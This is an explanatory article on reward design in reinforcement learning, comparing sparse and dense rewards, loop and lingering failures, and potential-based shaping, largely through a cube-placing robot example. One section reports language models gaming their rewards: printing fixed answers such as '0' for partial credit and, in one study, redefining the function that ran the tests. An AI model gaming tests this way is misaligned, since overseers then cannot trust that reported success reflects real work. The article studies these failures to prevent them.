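The waiting period doesn't solve this. If the cube has to stay put for 10 timesteps before each success reward, each round takes 20 timesteps, but the arm still collects about 2.5 in reward, compared with 0.56 for leaving the cube alone. Dense terms can create loops too, but here the success reward is enough to create one.

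The table compares four fixes with the original rule. It leaves out the waiting period and assumes that an arm that repeatedly places the cube leaves it on the shelf for one timestep each round.

| Rule | Return if the arm leaves the cube | Return if it removes and replaces the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for every placement | 0.61 | 5.1 |
| End the episode at the first success | 0.61 | Not possible |
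| Pay for the first placement only | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Pay only if the cube is on the shelf at the end | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pay on every timestep the cube is on the shelf | 48 | 5.1 |

**Ending the episode** on success is the simplest fix, and the cube task uses it. The main drawback is that the arm gets no training on what comes after success, so it doesn't learn to withdraw without knocking the cube off. The waiting period partly addresses this. Ending the episode also cuts off any dense reward, so the arm can sometimes earn more by delaying success.

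This fix depends heavily on an accurate success test, because a false success ends an attempt that might still have succeeded. Robometer recommends ending the episode once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures triggered this rule, but only 73% of successes did. The recommended reward also includes a penalty for every timestep, so triggering the rule early reduces the total penalty whichever drawer the robot opened. Training with the full recipe raised successes by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1.

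**Rewarding only the first placement** lets the episode continue, so the designer can add rewards for what the arm does next. But the value of a situation then depends on the past, because picking up a cube from the table can earn the reward only if the arm hasn't already received it. The policy therefore needs an extra input that records whether it has. The arm also loses no reward if it later knocks the cube off the shelf.

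**Rewarding only the final state** encourages the arm to leave the cube in place, but it delays the reward longer. Every success returns 0.14, whether the arm places the cube on the 50th timestep or the 200th, so placing it sooner earns no extra reward, and the reward comes longer after the early movements that lead to it. Rewarding only the final state can still be the practical choice when the test takes a lot of computation. Gumbsch and colleagues did so in their main experiments so that they had to query the vision-language model only once per episode.

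**Rewarding every timestep** that the cube is on the shelf encourages speed and discourages the arm from removing the cube. The 2017 Lego experiments used this rule in episodes of 150 timesteps, and an average return above 100 indicated that the arm could stack reliably. However, the arm also receives the reward on every timestep of any false success it can maintain. The rule changes the scale of the reward too. A quick success in the cube task now counts for 48 instead of 0.61, and the designer has to use the new figure when choosing a coefficient for a dense term.

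### Whether agents exploit sparse rewards less

A common argument for sparse rewards is that there are fewer ways to game them. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* describes a language model that was rewarded in training only when its program passed every sampled test within a time limit. According to the article, this kept the model from learning tricks such as printing memorized answers to public tests.

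*Agnostics* (2025) provides some evidence for this view. It trained a small language model to solve programming problems in Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test. Two further runs added a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but produced a wrong answer. The models from these two runs solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for the model trained without partial credit. The models trained with partial credit often ignored the problem and wrote a program that just printed a fixed answer, such as "0".

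A small reward for code that runs but gives a wrong answer can make printing "0" more rewarding than attempting a hard problem. Suppose passing every test earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0.2 and a crash earns 0. If a serious attempt passes every test 10% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and crashes otherwise, its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.18, which is less than the 0.2 that printing "0" always earns.

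*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a much smaller difference between sparse and dense rewards. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-4B on programming problems in a setting with a known loophole that let the model redefine the function that ran the tests. The standard reward was 3.0 for passing every test, with 0.5 for code that compiled. In the dense version, the model earned a share of the main reward for each test it passed. They ran each experiment ten times.

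Hacking became widespread slightly later with the dense reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and hacking ended at about the same level. The model discovered the loophole no later than it did without the dense reward, so the delay came between the first hack and widespread hacking. Wong and colleagues attribute the delay to the smaller advantage that early hacks received. Suppose one of four attempts hacks the tests and earns full marks, scaled here to 1. If the other three fail and earn nothing, the average is 0.25 and the hack's advantage is 0.75. If they earn 0.8, 0.4 and 0 for the tests they pass, the average is 0.55 and the advantage is 0.45. The advantage is still smaller after dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, at 1.17 compared with 1.73.

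The two results are compatible because the loopholes were in different places. In *Agnostics*, the partial credit itself created the loophole, so removing it helped. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the loophole was in the tests, and a model that replaced them could get the maximum reward under either scheme. Ten runs with one small model could also miss a modest difference. Keeping the reward sparse therefore avoids loopholes that added rewards create, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the success test. A designer still has to fix such flaws directly, in this case by running the tests where the model's code can't redefine them.

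## How small payments per timestep outweigh success

Even with a perfect success test, the arm may collect more reward without succeeding. It receives the success reward once, but it can receive a dense term on every timestep. A designer therefore has to compare the success reward with the most the dense term can total over an episode.

### Adding up a constant payment

If the agent receives a payment of c on each of H timesteps, the total without discounting is c·H. With discounting, it is

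c + γ·c + γ²·c + … + γ^(H−1)·c = c·(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ)

In the cube task, where H = 200 and γ = 0.99, this comes to 86.6c. However long the episode lasts, the total can't exceed c/(1 − γ), which is 100c here.

A reward of 0.01 on every timestep of an episode can outweigh a success reward of 1. The small rewards return 0.87 over the episode, while the success reward returns 0.61 if the arm places the cube on the 50th timestep.

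### Holding the cube instead of placing it

Suppose the designer sets c to 0.1, so the dense term is at most a tenth of the success reward on any timestep. The arm takes 60 timesteps to carry the cube to the shelf. Closeness averages 0.5 on the way, and the calculation treats it as constant for simplicity. The arm then receives 0.05 per timestep, or 2.26 in total after discounting. The success reward arrives on the 60th timestep and adds 0.99⁵⁹ = 0.55, for a return of about 2.8.

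If the arm makes the same approach but stops at closeness 0.9 and hovers there until time runs out, it still earns 2.26 for the approach. It then earns 0.09 on each of the remaining 140 timesteps, which adds 3.72 after discounting, for a return of about 6.0. Hovering earns more than placing after only 12 of those timesteps.

Both attempts earn the same amount for the approach, so the choice between them depends only on what follows. Placing the cube is better if

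0.55 > 0.9 × 41.3 × c

where 41.3 is the discounted number of timesteps from the 61st to the 200th. The coefficient must therefore be below about 0.015. That limit applies only to this pair of behaviours. An arm that holds the cube right against the shelf earns slightly more than one that stops at 0.9, and a safe coefficient has to make success better than every alternative.

The arm can get a slightly higher return, about 6.1, by hovering until the last timestep and then placing the cube. If the policy's inputs include the time remaining, an arm trained with c = 0.1 might therefore succeed on every attempt, but as late as possible. However, letting go at the end adds just about 0.14 to the return, so training only weakly favors a reliable release.

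### Lingering, cycling and quitting early

Hovering is one of three ways that rewards per timestep can give failure a higher total than success. All three depend on whether the dense reward is positive or negative and on what ends the episode.

| Failure | Dense term | Why the timing of the end matters | In the cube task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingering | Positive in good states | Success ends the payments | Holding the cube just short of the shelf |
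| Cycling | Positive for approaching, zero for retreating | A longer episode has room for more rounds | Moving the cube back and forth |
| Quitting early | Negative on every timestep | Failure ends the penalties | Knocking the cube off the table |

### Lingering

Lingering requires both a reward for being in a good state and a rule that stops this reward on success. If the episode continued after the arm placed the cube, closeness would be 1 on every later timestep, so hovering at a closeness of 0.9 would earn less reward than placing the cube.

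*SCoCaT* (2026) analyses the incentive to hover in spacecraft docking. It proves that if entering the goal gives no reward and ends all further reward, a craft that can hover in a state with positive reward should never enter, because it would lose that reward for the rest of the episode.

The paper's own reward continued after docking, and hovering earned 99% as much per timestep as being docked, so docking should have been slightly better. But the training method enforced safety limits by treating each violation as a chance that the episode would end. The researchers set this chance at 30% per timestep for docking speed, which reduced the value of staying at the goal to about 2% of what it would otherwise have been and made hovering much more rewarding than docking. *SCoCaT* attributes the failure to the termination rule, not the reward shaping, so checking only the size of the rewards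 would not reveal the problem.

Lingering can also involve movement. *Dejavu* (2025) rewards a robot for reaching views similar to ones in its stored experience, and warns that the robot could vibrate in place at a similar-looking pose, keeping the similarity high without making progress on the task. It therefore adds terms that discourage idling. Without them, the policy succeeded about as often but took noticeably longer. The success rate alone would not have shown this problem, nor would it show that an arm hovers until the last timestep.

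An agent that stops near the goal isn't necessarily exploiting its reward. In one attempt that Lee and colleagues analysed, a simulated humanoid pushed a box very close to its target and then stayed crouched against the box, which never came within the 0.1 metres that counted as success. The humanoid may have been collecting rewards for being close, or it may have been unable to manage the last push. A designer can investigate by comparing returns. If attempts that stop short have higher returns than attempts that finish, the reward is encouraging the agent to stop.

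### Cycling

If the agent is rewarded for moving towards the goal, instead of for being near it, it earns nothing by staying still. But if moving away isn't penalized, the agent can repeatedly back away and approach again, earning the reward each time.

The slides for Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture on Ng and colleagues' 1999 paper illustrate the problem with a bicycle on a row of positions. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. A designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a net reward of 1. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can repeat this until its total exceeds 100, without ever reaching the goal.

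In the cube task, suppose the arm receives a reward of c on each timestep that brings the cube closer to the shelf, and nothing otherwise. Moving the cube back and forth then yields c every two timesteps, up to 100c in an episode, or 43.5c after discounting. The arm receives more if it first carries the cube almost to the shelf. It then gets the same rewards for the approach as a successful arm, plus 70 more by moving the cube back and forth until time runs out. Those 70 rewards total 20.6c after discounting, so they outweigh the success reward of 0.55 if c is above about 0.027.

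This rule's second flaw is that it gives the same reward for moving a millimetre as for moving a centimetre, so an arm that creeps towards the shelf for all 200 timesteps collects 86.6c without ever turning back. Making the reward proportional to the distance covered removes the incentive to creep, because one trip then gives the same total at any speed, apart from discounting. The arm can still collect more by cycling, since it gets the reward again whenever it repeats part of the trip.

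*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a proportional reward of this kind. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through an opening in a wall or in a line of lava, within 324 timesteps. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1, and less if the agent was slow. The added reward was the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance, with no deduction when the distance increased.

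None of the 20 agents trained with this reward learned the task, and in tests they went round in loops in nearly every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, the added rewards totalled 11.0 to 11.5 without discounting. Going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions per round trip, because the agent has to turn round at each end. An agent doing this could have collected at most about 6.4, so the agents must have found longer loops, which need fewer turns for the distance covered.

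On the grid with the wall, agents trained without any added reward reached the goal in essentially every final test, so the added reward kept agents from learning an easy task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used small grids and a single training setup, so their result doesn't establish how often cycling occurs elsewhere, but it shows that an agent can find a loop so quickly that it never learns the task.

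### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

Three older cases appear repeatedly in discussions of reward shaping, often with details that differ from the original reports.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal is far away, about half of each lap brings the bicycle closer to it, so the agent earned the reward about half the time.

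The circles were 40 to 100 metres across and surrounded the start. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) wrongly describes them as small and near the goal. It also describes their reward as infinite, but the return from an endless loop is infinite only without discounting. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every timestep gives a return of at most 100.

Parr's version of the story differs from the failure that Randløv and Alstrøm reported. Parr warns that an agent given an added reward for balancing could collect it indefinitely by riding in circles if turning towards the goal risked a fall. Such lingering could happen. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes how the agent learned to balance with a punishment for falling as its only feedback. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay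 up for 1,000 seconds.

The two failures need different remedies. A penalty for riding away from the goal would remove the net reward for riding in circles, but it would not affect a reward for balancing.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* credits Ng and colleagues with the case of a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. According to Parr, it never tried to score, because the accumulated reward for touching the ball was larger than the reward for a goal.

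The vibration suggests that the robot was collecting rewards by touching the ball repeatedly rather than by staying in contact with it. If every timestep of contact had been rewarded, the robot could have collected just as much by resting against the ball. Vibrating helps if each new touch is rewarded, since the robot has to break contact before it can touch the ball again. For example, if a goal gave a reward of 1 and a touch gave 0.01, a robot that touched the ball on every second timestep would collect as much as a goal in 200 timesteps, ignoring discounting. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to added rewards that aren't differences in potential, where potential is a score given to each state.

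OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the computer game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route and are not directly rewarded for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and knocked over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

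DeepMind's 2020 post describes the points as a shaping reward for hitting green blocks, but according to OpenAI, they were the game's own score. There was no separate reward for finishing, so a smaller coefficient on the points wouldn't have helped. Halving the value of every target would have halved the return from both racing and circling, and circling would still have scored more. The reward function needed to reward finishing or give points for each target only once. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* changes another detail when it says that the agent exploited the track by repeatedly crashing into obstacles. The agent got its points from the targets and crashed as a side effect.

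### Quitting early

A designer might try to prevent lingering by making the dense term negative. In the cube task, the arm could lose c times the remaining distance on each timestep instead of earning c times the closeness. Changing the term from c·d to c·(d − 1) only subtracts c on every timestep, so the term still contains the same information about where the cube is.

If every episode lasted 200 timesteps, this deduction would lower every return by the same 86.6c and leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged. But episodes can end early, and shorter episodes have fewer deductions. Suppose an episode also ends if the cube falls to the floor. The table compares the returns at c = 0.1, assuming that an arm that knocks the cube to the floor does so on the fifth timestep, without first bringing it closer to the shelf.

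| Behaviour | Reward for closeness | Penalty for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Place the cube on the 60th timestep | 2.82 | −1.71 |
| Hover at closeness 0.9 until time runs out | 5.98 | −2.68 |
| Knock the cube off the table on the 5th timestep | 0 | −0.49 |

The penalty makes placing the cube better than hovering, but the arm now does best by getting rid of the cube immediately. For an arm that can reliably place the cube by the 60th timestep, placing it is better than getting rid of it if c is below about 0.031.

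The limit is much lower for an arm that is still learning. Suppose it places the cube on the 60th timestep in one attempt out of ten and otherwise leaves it where it was until time runs out. Each failure brings a penalty of 86.6c, so trying is better than quitting only if c is below about 0.0007. An arm can therefore learn to quit under a penalty that would be harmless to a skilled one. Once it quits on almost every attempt, it gets little practice at placing the cube and may never become skilled.

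One remedy is to penalize failure by at least the total timestep penalty the agent avoids by ending the episode early. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control* (2020) gave a character 1 for reaching an object and subtracted 0.0005 on every timestep. It set this penalty close to 1 divided by the number of timesteps, so that a full episode of penalties would total about 1 and not swamp the other rewards. Leaving the training area ended the episode but also subtracted 1, so the character couldn't gain by leaving. In the cube task, a penalty of 86.6c for knocking the cube off the table would ensure that quitting never loses less reward than waiting for time to run out. *π∗0.6*, which subtracts 1 per timestep, has the same kind of protection in its large penalty for failure.

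The other remedy is to let the penalties continue after a failure. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deducts 1 per timestep and ends the episode only when the agent reaches the goal. If time runs out, the agent returns to a starting position, receives a further penalty and keeps going. In the paper's example, the time limit is 100 timesteps and the penalty for a reset is 20. An agent that runs out of time three times and then reaches the goal in 25 timesteps gets a return of −385, with −300 from the three failed attempts, −60 from the resets and −25 from the last attempt. The designer of the cube task could apply the same rule by putting a fallen cube back on the table and continuing the episode.

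Penalties don't always encourage an agent to end an episode early. The bicycle agent lost reward only when it fell, not at each timestep while it rode, so it gained nothing by falling sooner.

### Changes that rescale the dense total

The balance between the dense reward and the success reward can shift even if the designer never changes c or R. Without discounting, doubling the episode length doubles the maximum total of a constant dense reward but leaves the success reward the same. Doubling the control frequency (the number of actions the arm takes per second) has the same effect, because the arm then receives the dense reward twice as many times per second.

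The table repeats the comparison between placing the cube and hovering at closeness 0.9. In the rows with a doubled control frequency, an episode has 400 timesteps and the approach takes 120, but their durations in seconds are unchanged.

| Setting | Total of c over a full episode | Placing wins if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original task: 200 timesteps, γ = 0.99 | 86.6c | 0.0149 |
| Time limit doubled, γ = 0.99 | 98.2c | 0.0116 |
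| Control frequency doubled, γ = 0.99 | 98.2c | 0.0119 |
| Control frequency doubled, γ = 0.995 | 173c | 0.0074 |
| 200 timesteps, γ = 1 | 200c | 0.0079 |
| Time limit doubled, γ = 1 | 400c | 0.0033 |

With γ = 0.99, doubling the number of timesteps raises the discounted total of the per-timestep rewards by only 13%, because later rewards count for so little. But at the new control frequency, a reward one second away is twice as many timesteps away, so the same γ discounts it more. To keep the discount per second the same as before, a designer has to raise γ to about 0.995. The total then doubles, and the limit on c falls by half.

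With a coefficient of 0.01, placing earned more reward than this form of hovering in the original task, but hovering earns more after the designer doubles the control frequency and adjusts γ to match.

Without discounting, doubling the time limit from 200 timesteps to 400 more than halves the largest reward per timestep at which success still earns more than hovering. The arm still needs only 60 timesteps to reach the shelf, so the time available for hovering grows from 140 timesteps to 340.

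For a reward based on closeness, the designer can avoid the effect of control frequency by setting a rate per second and multiplying it by the timestep length. Doubling the frequency then halves the reward at each timestep. Changes to the time limit or to γ still require a new calculation, because both change how much reward the arm can collect by delaying success.

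## Dense terms that pay nothing for going in circles

A designer should choose the form of a dense term before its size. If the term rewards every timestep near the goal, or every approach to it, a longer episode or a higher discount factor may make a safe coefficient unsafe. Other forms limit the total dense reward regardless of episode length, and potential-based shaping makes that total the same for every policy.

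### Rewarding the change in a score

The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential. The dense term on each timestep is

F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states, where the agent receives the discounted change in height as reward. In the cube task, the potential can be c·d, the coefficient times closeness. The arm then gains reward for carrying the cube towards the shelf and loses it for carrying the cube away.

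Suppose an episode lasts three timesteps and passes through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. The discounted sum of the dense terms is

(γ·Φ₁ − Φ₀) + γ·(γ·Φ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²·(γ·Φ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³·Φ₃ − Φ₀

The term γ·Φ₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and γ²·Φ₂ cancels in the same way. In an episode of T timesteps, everything cancels except

γ^T·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

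If the last state has a potential of zero, the dense term totals −Φ(first state). The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so this total is the same for every policy and doesn't change how policies rank. In the cube task, closeness is 0 at the start, so the dense term adds zero to the return of every attempt.

From any state s onwards, the dense terms total −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next. They therefore change the expected return of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. A policy whose return is 0.05 below the best possible is still 0.05 below it after shaping.

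### One loop under two rules

Suppose the arm has brought the cube to a closeness of 0.9, then moves it back to 0.8 and forward again. The table compares a reward given only for moving closer, in proportion to the distance covered, with a potential-based term. Both use c = 1.

| Movement | Approach alone | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.9 back to 0.8 | 0 | 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.108 |
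| From 0.8 forward to 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.091 |
| Round trip, discounted | 0.099 | −0.018 |

An arm that reaches a closeness of 0.9 on the 60th timestep has time left for 70 round trips. With the reward for approach alone, these trips add about 2.1 to the return, almost four times the 0.55 the arm would get for placing the cube.

With the potential-based term, the arm loses 0.018 on each trip. The term's discounted total for the episode stays the same, because the arm must also give up its 0.9 of potential by the end, and a two-timestep loop delays that deduction, which discounting then shrinks by the same 0.018. The loop lowers the return only by delaying the success reward by two timesteps.

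### Sufficient and necessary

Ng and colleagues proved that this form is both sufficient and necessary for leaving the optimal policy unchanged. Sufficiency means that any potential-based term, even one with a poorly chosen potential, leaves the same policies optimal. The term must use the same γ as the return. If γ is 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach an end state that gives no further reward and has a potential of zero.

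Necessity means that for any other kind of dense term, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy optimal. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* point out that the proof assumes the probabilities of moving from one state to another can be anything. In a particular task these probabilities are fixed, so a term of another form may be harmless. For example, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) observes that a term whose expected value is the same for every action in every state wouldn't alter the policy in a task that never ends.

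The reward for closeness in the cube task isn't a difference in potentials either, but if its coefficient is small enough, placing the cube still earns more reward than holding it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task. Ng and colleagues' result is most useful to a designer who doesn't know the task's probabilities, because a potential-based term is safe whatever they are.

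### The potential of the last state

The guarantee requires the last state to have a potential of zero. Otherwise γ^T·Φ(last state) remains in the return, and the agent can change this term by influencing where and when the episode ends.

The theorem allows any potential, so a designer might choose c = 5 for the cube task. Suppose again that an episode also ends when the cube falls to the floor, and that by the 20th timestep the arm can throw the cube to a spot on the floor where its closeness is 0.9. The table gives the return from three behaviours, depending on which endings set the potential to zero.

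| Behaviour | No ending | Success only | Every ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cube on the 60th timestep | 3.29 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hover at closeness 0.9 until time runs out | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Throw the cube to the floor on the 20th timestep | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0 |

If the last state always keeps its potential, throwing the cube gets a higher return than placing it. If the designer sets the potential to zero only on success, even hovering gets a higher return than placing the cube, because the arm loses its potential when it succeeds but keeps it when it hovers. Only the last column has the same returns as the success reward alone.

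Grześ demonstrated the problem with an agent that can move to either of two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the second. Shaping changes the rewards to 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

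The fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when time runs out. The dense term on the last timestep is then −Φ(present state). The same state can still have its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

Omitting the dense term on the last timestep, as Grześ had earlier suggested, only moves the distortion back by one timestep, because the agent then keeps the potential of the second-to-last state. Giving every end state the same nonzero potential works only without discounting. With discounting, a positive potential would reward the agent for ending the episode sooner, even by failing.

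### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora's paper shows that a potential-based term adds little information in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state.

Suppose two arms use this algorithm with Φ = d. The first receives the potential-based term and starts with every estimate at 0. The second receives no dense term, but starts with every estimate equal to the state's potential. Both then move the cube from a closeness of 0.5 to 0.6. The first arm gets a reward of 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094, and since its estimates are all 0, its error is also 0.094. The second gets no reward, but its estimates for the two states are 0.5 and 0.6, so its error is 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094 too.

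Wiewiora proved that the two learners make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences. In any state s, their estimates for every action always differ by the same amount, Φ(s). They therefore choose each action with the same probability if their choice depends only on the differences between the estimates for different actions, as it does in nearly all common methods.

A potential-based term is thus equivalent to an initial guess about how good each state is. The ideal guess is the best return available from each state. With this potential, the best action in each state has an expected reward of zero and every worse action has a negative expected reward, so the agent needs to look only one timestep ahead. Ng and colleagues approximated this potential on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time. The agent needed roughly 1.25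 moves per square of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora notes that the time an agent takes to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but grows only polynomially if they are too high and actions have predictable results.

Whether a potential-based term helps an agent that has never succeeded also depends on the algorithm. Q-learning can use the term because it updates its estimates partway through an episode. Methods that calculate one advantage for a whole attempt can't use it when every attempt starts from the same state and fails. If eight attempts do so, each receives the same total of −Φ(first state), so every advantage is still zero.

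When an agent stores its estimates in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates directly and leaving the reward unchanged. Setting them is harder with a neural network, whose initial estimates depend on random weights, so the dense term is more useful with a network.

### Simpler rules

Designers often use simpler rules that prevent loops without guaranteeing the same optimal policy. The table compares them in the cube task, ignoring discounting.

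| Dense term | Net reward for repeating a loop | Largest total in an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness on every timestep | Positive | 200c |
| Each milestone once | 0 | Sum of the milestone payments |
| Improvement on the best closeness so far | 0 | c |
| Change in closeness, positive or negative | 0 | c |
| Repeatable bonuses, subtracted again on success | Positive if the attempt fails | Depends on the episode length |
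| Potential-based, with zero at every ending | 0 | 0 |

A designer might reward each milestone only once, giving the arm 0.1 for touching the cube, 0.2 for gripping it and 0.3 for lifting it. The arm can then collect at most 0.6 from these steps in one attempt, however often it repeats them. A successful attempt collects the same rewards along the way, so the arm gains nothing by stopping after it lifts the cube.

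This changes if a milestone isn't part of the best route. Suppose the arm also earns 0.1 for raising the cube higher than the task requires, which takes 10 extra timesteps. Placing the cube on the 70th timestep instead of the 60th lowers the discounted success reward by 0.053, but collecting the bonus on the 30th timestep adds 0.075, so the arm earns more by taking the detour.

The policy also needs a record of the milestones already reached, as it does when only the first placement earns a reward. Ng and colleagues included such a record in a grid task where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. They estimated the potential from the number of flags collected, so each new flag raised it by a fixed amount.

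Rewarding the arm only for a new best distance works without milestones. If the arm brings the cube to a closeness of 0.6, lets it slip to 0.4 and then carries it to 0.7, it earns 0.6c for the first approach and 0.1c for beating its record. It earns nothing more for hovering or for moving the cube back and forth. But it also earns nothing while it carries a dropped cube back to where it was, so the rule doesn't train it to recover from mistakes. As with milestones, the policy needs the record as an input.

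A designer who penalizes retreat as much as they reward approach doesn't need to keep a record. In the same example, the arm gains 0.6c, loses 0.2c and gains 0.3c. The total is again 0.7c, and the arm is rewarded for recovering the cube.

Under both distance rules, a failed attempt keeps the reward it has earned, so with a very large coefficient, failure can still return more than success. At c = 10, throwing the cube so that it lands on the floor at a closeness of 0.9 within 20 timesteps returns 8.2, while carrying it steadily to the shelf and placing it on the 60th timestep returns 8.1. The throw returns more because it collects most of the distance reward sooner.

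If the designer subtracts all earlier bonuses when the arm succeeds, detours add nothing to a successful attempt's total reward. The deduction must allow for discounting to cancel a bonus exactly. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 on the 10th timestep requires a deduction of 0.01/0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.017, on the 60th. But an arm that fails keeps its bonuses, and if they can total more than the success reward, failing is better than succeeding. Subtracting the bonuses at every ending, including failures and timeouts, removes this incentive.

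### Why scale and offset still affect learning

Even when the potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, its size affects how quickly an agent finds that policy. With c = 5 and zero potential at every ending, the arm receives 1 for placing the cube but gives back almost 5 on the same timestep, for a net reward of about −4. The return for the whole episode is correct, but after its first success, a Q-learner whose estimates start at 0 would lower its estimate for releasing the cube.

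*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) gives limits that avoid this. If the estimates start at 0 and the only other reward is R for success, the potential just before an ending must be between 0 and R. Success then has a positive net reward and any other ending has a negative one. For the cube task, c must therefore be at most 1.

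The discount factor can also make correct movements look bad. Müller and Kudenko show that when potentials are positive, the dense term is negative for any improvement smaller than

((1 − γ)/γ)·Φ(present state)

With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, an arm that takes 60 timesteps to reach the shelf improves closeness by 0.017 per timestep, which is always enough to keep the reward positive. An arm that takes 150 timesteps improves it by only 0.0067 per timestep, so once closeness passes 0.66 it receives a negative reward even though it is moving correctly. Moving forward is still better than staying still, which gives an even lower reward. But a learner that has tried only the forward movement may lower its estimate of that movement's value and switch to a worse one.

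Müller and Kudenko also tested the effect of the initial estimates. On a 25 × 25 grid with a reward only at the goal, they used the ideal potential, which is the best return available from each state. A Q-learner that started with estimates of 0 converged quickly, but with initial estimates of −1 or 1 it didn't converge within 100,000 training steps. If the estimates start too high, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start too low, a bad action can look better than the ones it hasn't tried.

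Their remedy is to add the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states. This adds b to the reward on every timestep except the last. For a task with a reward of −1 per timestep, b = 1 cancels the penalty and leaves only the guidance from the potential. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, a deep Q-network solved the task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1. In a pole-balancing task with a reward of 1 per timestep, values of b above zero reduced performance to almost nothing.

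The offset changes the reward on the last timestep by much more than b, because the potential of the end state stays at zero. With a discount factor of 0.95, b = 1 lowers every other potential by 20, so the agent receives 20 more reward when an episode ends, even by timeout. In a grid task with a penalty of 1 per move, some agents kept returning to a square where time had previously run out. Runs with this offset either converged very quickly or failed to converge within the training budget.

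### Potential-based terms on a running robot

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, compared the two forms on a much larger problem, training a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds by controlling ten leg joints. The main rewards were for matching the commands, with penalties for falling and for rough or forceful movements. The researchers then added terms for keeping the body upright and 0.6 metres high, and for keeping the legs symmetrical. One version rewarded these qualities at every timestep, and the other rewarded changes in them.

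They ran each version ten times and compared the policies by their main rewards alone. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher main reward. Its variance between runs was also lower, at 0.95 compared with 1.91 for direct terms and 2.03 for no added terms.

The two versions differed more when the researchers varied the weight of each added term from a tenth to ten times its original value. With large weights on the direct terms, the robot satisfied the added term but ran worse. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, since a runner leans and sways. Changing the weights affected the potential-based version much less. At the original weights, the robot with direct terms ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the robot with potential-based terms ran at 0.639 metres.

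This experiment didn't test the exact theorem. Jeon and colleagues found that discounting the next potential made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the dense term but kept it at 0.99 for the return. The change leaves a small direct reward in place, because

Φ(next) − Φ(present) = [γ·Φ(next) − Φ(present)] + (1 − γ)·Φ(next)

The part in square brackets is potential-based, and the rest is a direct reward with 1% of the weight. The upright term had a weight of 1 in the potential-based version and 5 in the direct version, so the direct reward left in the potential-based version was 500 times weaker than the original direct term. It was still 50 times weaker after a tenfold increase, which may partly explain why changing the weights affected the results so little.

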